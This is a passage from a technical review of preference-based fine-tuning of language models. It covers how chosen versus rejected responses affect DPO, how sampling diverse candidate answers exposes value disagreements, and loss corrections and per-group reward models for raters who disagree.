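| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. Widening the quality gap within pairs while keeping the chosen responses the same raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

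The researchers also paired fixed, high-quality chosen responses with rejected ones that the policy wrote during training. Their theory predicts that DPO then behaves much like plain imitation of the chosen responses. With UltraFeedback prompts, the win rates were close, at 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for imitation.

A rater who compares two poor answers can therefore give a correct label that does little to improve the policy. But the experiments used a reward model to score quality and another model to judge the results, so they do not show which chosen responses people would want on reflection. Overall quality seems to depend mostly on the chosen responses, while a habit such as sycophancy can depend more on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

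### Candidates that are too alike

Raters can express a preference only if the responses they compare differ in a way they care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, a religious rater will pick the better secular answer, and the dataset will not show that they wanted a religious one.

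To find out how common this is, the researchers asked 21 leading language models the same questions as their survey participants and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular values and self-expression (which emphasises personal autonomy) and away from tradition and "survival" values (which emphasise economic and physical security). Together, the models' answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If that chance were the same for every prompt, a single answer would be traditional about 4% of the time, and only about 8% of random pairs would include one traditional answer and one non-traditional answer. Raising the sampling temperature made the wording more random but did not reliably make the values more varied.

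They then tested how this affects training. They took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o always choose the answer closer to one target value, such as tradition, so the labels had a single, consistent aim. They trained two Llama models with several methods, including DPO, and used the same judge to compare each model's answers before and after training. When the candidate answers were independent samples, the fine-tuned models' answers were judged closer to the target in barely more than half of the comparisons. This was true even with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models.

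To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response tends to differ from the others. With this method, 60% of sets contained a traditional answer, and fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of comparisons.

Using the same judge for labelling and evaluation is reasonable here, because the question was whether training could change the models' answers at all. But people did not check whether the new answers suited users with those values. A model asked for diverse values may caricature a religious answer, and religious raters would then have to choose between the caricature and a secular answer.

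Reinforcement learning did no better on the similar candidates. The researchers tested GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples new answers during training, and scored each answer against a candidate from the dataset. They did not use a learned reward model, as the classical method does, but such a model would have had to learn from the same uninformative pairs.

The team used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the survey's five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Varied candidate responses and a broad rater pool make disagreements visible, but ordinary DPO would still combine the conflicting preferences into something like a Borda count.

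### Using what is known about each rater

No method can find the response with the highest average reward from anonymous labels, however many there are. If 58.5% of labels favour response A over response B, everyone may prefer A by 0.34 points, or 80% of people may prefer A by one point while 20% prefer B by six. In the second case, B's average reward is 0.4 points higher than A's.

Linking two labels from the same person can tell these populations apart. If raters judged the pair twice, independently, 34% would choose A both times in the first population and 43% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use this extra information to correct DPO. Let $h$ be the policy's gap in implicit reward between A and B, and $V$ the variance of that gap across user types. They replace DPO's predicted preference, $\sigma(h)$, with

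$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V, \qquad V \approx \frac{J - P^2}{\sigma'(h)^2}.$$

$P$ is the share of people who choose A, and $J$ is the probability that the same person would choose A both times if asked twice. Developers do not have to repeat every question, because a separate model can learn to predict $J$ from pairs of different questions that the same person answered.

In a simulation with three user types, DPO favoured a compromise response even though the two extremes had higher average reward, and the correction moved the policy towards the extremes. In theory, $\alpha$ should be 1, but larger values worked better, possibly in part because the formula underestimates strong preferences. In the example with the 20% minority, the true variance is 7.8, but the formula gives only 1.5 even at the correct average gap, because a choice probability cannot go below zero however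 much someone dislikes a response.

Other corrected losses instead address uncertainty about the preference share. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, train against the worst plausible value of that share. If an estimated 60% prefer the response that the policy favours, and the allowed error $\rho$ is 0.04, the loss uses about 50% instead. This makes the policy less confident about contested pairs, but it does not identify who disagrees or measure how strongly. The method also treats the prompts and responses as reliable, so it does not correct an unbalanced choice of comparisons. It needs an estimated share for each pair, and the correction has no effect if the developer has only one label and treats it as certain.

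#### A label from every type

With more information, a direct method can learn the right policy. Suppose a developer knows the user types and collects one label from each type on every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$. Among the cases where all types agree, the odds of one response over the other are therefore

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

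where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s score difference. The exponent is the average difference times the number of types. DPO can therefore learn the average reward if it trains only on unanimous pairs and multiplies the policy's gap by the number of types.

This drawback is severe when people disagree most. In the example with average rewards of 4.5 and 5, the two types agree about the first two responses only 0.9% of the time. When they agree, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for the second response, which correctly gives an average lead of 0.5. But they agree only when one type chooses against its usual preference, so if raters also clicked the wrong answer 2% of the time, the odds would fall to about 1.2 to 1 and the estimated lead to less than 0.1.

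Shirali and colleagues prove that any loss that leads to the right policy with unlimited data must ignore every pair of responses on which user types disagree. The proof assumes that there are more than three user types, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the loss depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give them. Under these assumptions, a direct method has to give up either accuracy or most of its data on contested subjects.

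The researchers tested the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's conversations relabelled by three artificial types of rater with preferences for long, short and medium texts. DPO's implicit reward matched the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs with ordinary labels and 71.7% with unanimous ones. Separate reward models did much better, at 89.6% and 93.9%. The researchers kept drawing labels for each pair until the types agreed, so they never had to discard a pair, but a developer with real raters would have to discard some.

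#### Separate reward models

These results favour training a reward model for each user type. The developer averages the models' scores, relabels the preference pairs with the average, and then trains the policy with DPO. This avoids reinforcement learning and uses every label, including those for pairs on which user types disagree, but the developer must train and store several reward models.

Each model also needs enough labels. The median rater made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, which is few for modeling one person's taste, so developers would normally have to group people. Grouping by country or age is easy, but the five-country survey found wide differences within each country. Inferring groups from the labels requires further assumptions about how tastes vary.

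A developer could also train a separate policy for each group instead of averaging across them. This would suit differences over length or tone, where a compromise may please nobody. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. If most members of a group share a false belief, a policy trained only on their choices will learn to confirm it.
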